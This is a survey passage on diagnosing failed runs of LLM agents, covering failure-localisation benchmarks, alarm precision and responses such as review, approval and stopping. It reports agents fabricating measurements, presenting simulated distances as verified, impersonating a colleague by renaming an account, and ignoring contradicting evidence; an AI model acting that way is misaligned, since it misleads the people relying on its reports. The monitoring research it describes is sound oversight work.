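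These signals come from the result of the run instead of its trace, and they revealed problems that other agents had missed. The four frameworks that divide the work among several agents produced 115 of the confirmed failures. In 87 of those, a reviewer agent failed to stop the insecure code. In one case, the plan did not mention restricting which files a user could open, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the program met the plan's requirements.

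The 170 failures are 17% of the runs, but this isn't an estimate of how often coding agents fail silently. The researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of patterns they had already seen, and they used a single, older model. The count also excludes any insecure code that neither signal flagged, because the manual review covered only the 252 flagged runs.

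## Finding the faulty step and acting on an alarm

An alarm indicates that a run may have failed, but not where it went wrong. To fix the agent, an engineer has to find the faulty step, possibly among hundreds of spans. Some automated methods mark every error in a trace, while others identify the one step that decided the outcome.

### Marking every error in a trace

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 148 traces. Most are from agents answering research questions from the GAIA collection, and the rest are from an agent fixing software bugs from SWE-bench. Four annotators with debugging experience marked 841 errors, recording the span, category and impact of each. Annotating a single trace took them 30 to 40 minutes.

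The researchers then gave language models whole traces and asked them to list the errors. In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the span and the category of 18.3% of errors on GAIA and 5.0% on SWE-bench. Three of the eight models couldn't process the full SWE-bench traces, which average more than 600,000 tokens.

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much higher scores by judging each model call and tool call separately. They also checked the whole run for problems such as repeated calls. In one run, an agent had to find two measurements in a video and eventually made them up. Both kinds of check caught the invented measurements, but only the checks on individual calls found a malformed tool call, and only the whole-run checks found that the agent kept repeating failed calls.

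| Method | GAIA: right span | GAIA: right span and category | SWE-bench: right span | SWE-bench: right span and category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 18.3% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 14.6% | 7.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, separate checks | 82.3% | 61.6% | 86.0% | 63.8% |

GPT-5.4 did far better with separate checks than with the whole trace, so the method clearly matters. But these scores measure only the share of reported errors that match a marked one, so a system that reported one obvious error per trace and missed all the others could score 100%. About 29% of the spans in TRAIL contain an error, so picking spans at random would be right about 29% of the time. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which developed the framework. An independent test that also counted missed errors would be more informative.

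The labels have faults too. In one trace, an agent made the same malformed call several times. The annotators blamed the tool call in two of the steps and the model call in the next two, so a system that consistently blamed either one would lose points.

Finding errors this way also doesn't show whether a run failed. By default, the framework marks a run as failed if any of its spans fails. If it wrongly marked 5% of good spans as failed, and these mistakes were independent, it would wrongly mark 79% of good 30-span runs as failed (1 − 0.95³⁰).

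### Naming the step that decided the outcome

Many errors in a failed run have nothing to do with the failure. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, define the critical step as

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would have turned the failure into a success

where the steps before t stay the same and the rest of the run goes correctly. Suppose the returns agent miscounts the days at step 2, repeats the number at step 3 and issues a refund at step 5. Correcting any of these steps could have prevented the refund, but step 2 is the critical one because it comes first.

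Three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or nearly eight per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the 331 non-critical errors, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained uncorrected but had no later effect.

The TRAJDEBUG method tries to filter out these harmless errors. It first summarises the run at three levels of detail, so that a language model can read the current step in full and distant steps in brief. The model then checks each step for contradictions, and must quote both the wrong statement and the instruction, observation or earlier statement it contradicts. Next, the method groups contradictions about the same matter and drops errors that the agent repaired or that did not affect the outcome, but it keeps a repaired error if the repair took up more than half the run. Finally, the model chooses the critical step from the remaining candidates.

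On seven datasets with 869 failed runs in total, TRAJDEBUG, using Qwen3-235B, identified the exact critical step in 34.1% of cases on average. The same model reached 25.7% when asked for the step directly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model asked directly, reached 31.3%. On the 400 customer service runs, TRAJDEBUG beat Gemini by one run. On programming runs, which averaged 120 steps, it found 21 of 86 critical steps, compared with 15 for the best model asked directly.

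These tests count an answer as wrong even if it is only one step off, although people don't always agree on which step is faulty. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.91 for the customer service runs but 0.67 for the programming runs.

Qi and colleagues also turned the diagnoses into advice and had an agent retry the tasks it had failed. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a model that only read the failed run raised it to 87.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the more elaborate method. The researchers don't report a success rate for retries without advice. In a more realistic test, the agent received advice based on failures in other tasks and solved 148 of 176 new tasks, compared with 138 without advice.

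### Rules that never read the run

A method can also score well because the labelled step is easy to guess. Naagarajan and Streif studied customer service runs in which most failures were omissions. For these, they labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, which was usually the last one. Always guessing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs, but only 15% of the time on a fourth set, where the agent more often made a harmful change.

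They therefore recommend reporting the gain over the best position rule:

L = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

Each candidate rule always names the same step: the first, middle or last. To avoid rewarding a lucky choice of rule, researchers can pick the best one on a random half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and repeat this many times. On one set of runs, a method based on the model's internal states named the right step 31% of the time, 36 points less than always naming the last step (67%).

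To find out how many failures have a decisive step, the researchers replayed each run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures had a step after which they couldn't. On a set of 38 failures with such a step, the best position rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. For most of the 596 failures, the question of which step made failure unavoidable has no answer, though an engineer may still want to know where the agent gave up.

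Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to published results on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed multi-agent runs in which people labelled the decisive step. In 126 of the runs, a manager agent assembled a team for the task, and a fixed team called Magentic-One produced the other 58. The table shows the accuracy of four later methods (RAFFLES, AgenTracer, CORRECT and CHIEF) and whether statistical tests confirmed a gain over the best position rule.

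| Method | Assembled teams | Fixed team |
|---|---|---|
| Best position rule | 15.9% (always first) | 12.1% (always last) |
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, confirmed | 27.6%, confirmed |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3%, confirmed | 20.7%, not confirmed |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, confirmed | 17.2%, not confirmed |
| CHIEF | not given | 29.3%, confirmed |
| Benchmark's own best method | 25.4%, not confirmed | 8.6%, not confirmed |

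On the assembled teams, RAFFLES, AgenTracer and CORRECT also beat a stronger baseline, which is to always name the second step as the faulty one. This baseline is right in 26.0% of those runs, more often than the benchmark's own best method.

TRAJDEBUG scored 48.4% on the assembled teams, far above either rule. On the fixed team it found the faulty step in 13 of 58 runs, only one more than AgenTracer-8B, so its advantage there is uncertain. CHIEF's score on the fixed team fell from 29.3% to 19.0% when Qi and colleagues ran it with their own model. An operator can't assume that one of these methods will match its published accuracy.

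Some of the labels for the fixed team also omit part of what happened. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the raw traces and found that the model provider's content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of the 58 runs. In 25 of those 26, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Of those 25 runs, 21 are labelled as the fault of one of the other agents. A text search can find such crashes, so operators should run one before asking a model which agent was at fault.

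### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues also studied how faults developed in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from Who&When. Claude read each trace in full and recorded where the fault began, whether anything in the trace contradicted it and how the agents responded.

In the Who&When runs, the fault typically began 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a median gap of 67% of the run. A monitor that reads only the final answer could therefore detect the failure only after most of the time to intervene had passed. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the fault earlier than the human label did, often because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on.

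In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the mistake before the failure. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the wrong information. The agents usually changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

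That last finding is less surprising because the study included only failed runs and, for each one, recorded a fault whose consequences had reached the failure. A fault that the agent had completely repaired would not have qualified. Qi and colleagues found that agents did repair most of their non-critical errors. The study of failed runs also can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions, which would cause false alarms. No human checked Claude's records, although the starting point Claude chose was within one step of the human label in 59% of the Who&When runs.

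For each run, Claude judged which safeguards could have caught the fault:

| Safeguard | Runs in which it could have caught the fault |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Fixed task requirements, set at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |

The researchers didn't rerun the agents with these safeguards, so the figures are not measured success rates. Restoring the agent's own state to what it was before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it.

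Restoring an agent's state may not undo everything it did. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague for a file location. It renamed its chat account after that colleague, sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A limit on turns without progress would have ended the wait, but restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

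### Testing a suspicion on many traces

An engineer can't tell from one failed run whether its fault is common. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates this in two stages. Agents called Scouts read a sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Each Investigator then tests one hypothesis on every trace. It uses a language model to extract the relevant feature, then ordinary code to count it and compare groups, such as successful and failed runs. The final report states how often each confirmed pattern occurs and identifies traces that a reader can check.

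In one set of exam questions, agents used Python in 112 of the runs that ended with a wrong answer. In 94 of these, the code ran without error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Some agents cross-checked their results, but none of the 19 cross-checks revealed the problem because they relied on the same wrong model. A signal based on tool errors would miss these runs.

To test whether such reports are useful, the researchers asked experts to improve the software around an agent. Success rates rose by 30.4 points with reports from Insights Generator and by 16.2 points with those from the next-best system (p = 0.016). Insights Generator comes from Scale AI, which also ran the comparison.

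The system extracts features from finished traces, so the agent doesn't have to fill in extra fields while it works. But a search through many hypotheses can find patterns that fit by chance. An operator should confirm a pattern on new runs before using it to trigger alarms.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent does 1,000 runs and 50 of them fail. A detector catches 25 of the failures, misses the other 25, and wrongly flags 10% of the 950 good runs. It raises 25 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only 21% of its alarms are real.

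In general, if r is the share of failures the detector catches, f the share of good runs it flags and π the share of runs that fail, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The next table keeps r at one half and varies the other two numbers.

| Runs that fail | Precision if the detector flags 10% of good runs | Precision if it flags 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 86% |
| 5% | 21% | 57% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% |

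A stricter threshold would usually also catch fewer failures, so the real improvement from the second column to the third would be smaller. Reducing false alarms still matters a great deal when failures are rare, because catching every failure in the example with the same 95 false alarms would raise precision only to 34%.

A test with many failed runs can make a detector look far more precise than it would be in use. Naagarajan and Streif combined three signals into a detector that caught 63% of failures and flagged 10% of good runs. Its precision was 98% in a test where 87% of the runs had failed. With the same error rates, precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did.

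### Choosing a response

At 21% precision, most alarms are false, so an alarm should usually prompt a review of the run rather than stop it. If each review takes five minutes, checking all 120 alarms takes ten hours and finds 25 failures, or one every 24 minutes. Reviewing random runs would find one every 100 minutes. Reviewers with less time can start with the highest scores, as Naagarajan and Streif recommend. Reviewers should also check some of the 880 runs that raised no alarm, which contain the other 25 failures. A method such as TRAJDEBUG can suggest where to start reading, but reviewers shouldn't rely on it to find the exact faulty step.

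Checking the environment can remove many false alarms before a person reviews them. In the returns example, a program could compare the refund with the delivery date and the shop's rules. Suppose this check confirms 80% of the real failures among the alarms and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. About 20 real failures and 2 good runs would remain, for a precision of about 91%. This works only if the environment contains something to check.

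Asking for approval makes sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as a large payment, but it would delay 95 good runs to give a person the chance to stop 25 bad ones. With about four unnecessary requests for every useful one, the person might start approving them without looking closely, so each request should show the evidence behind the alarm, such as the tool result that contradicts the agent's claim.

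Stopping every flagged run would prevent 25 failures but also end 95 runs that would have succeeded. The share of all runs that succeed would fall from 95% to 85.5%. If p is the precision, B the loss avoided by stopping a bad run and C the cost of stopping a good one, stopping is worthwhile when

pB > (1 − p)C

With 25 real alarms and 95 false ones, B has to be more than 3.8 times C. This may be true for a money transfer but not for a routine answer to a customer. At the second check's 91% precision, B could be as little as a tenth of C.

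| Response | Effect on the 95 good runs | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Rank for review | none, if review happens afterwards | mistakes that someone can still correct |
| Check the environment | a short delay | outcomes that software can verify |
| Ask for approval | a wait for a person | costly or irreversible actions |
| Stop the run | the task remains unfinished | confirmed faults or very large potential losses |

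Asking for approval or stopping the run helps only if the alarm comes before the harmful action. A detector that scores complete runs is too late, so the operator has to compute the signal after each step and measure its precision at that point. Before restarting a stopped run, the operator also has to correct the agent's wrong plan or belief, or the agent may repeat the mistake.

The operator should record every alarm and the response to it. Naagarajan and Streif warn that someone could use a lightweight detector to find failed runs and quietly discard them, which would make the agent look more reliable than it is.
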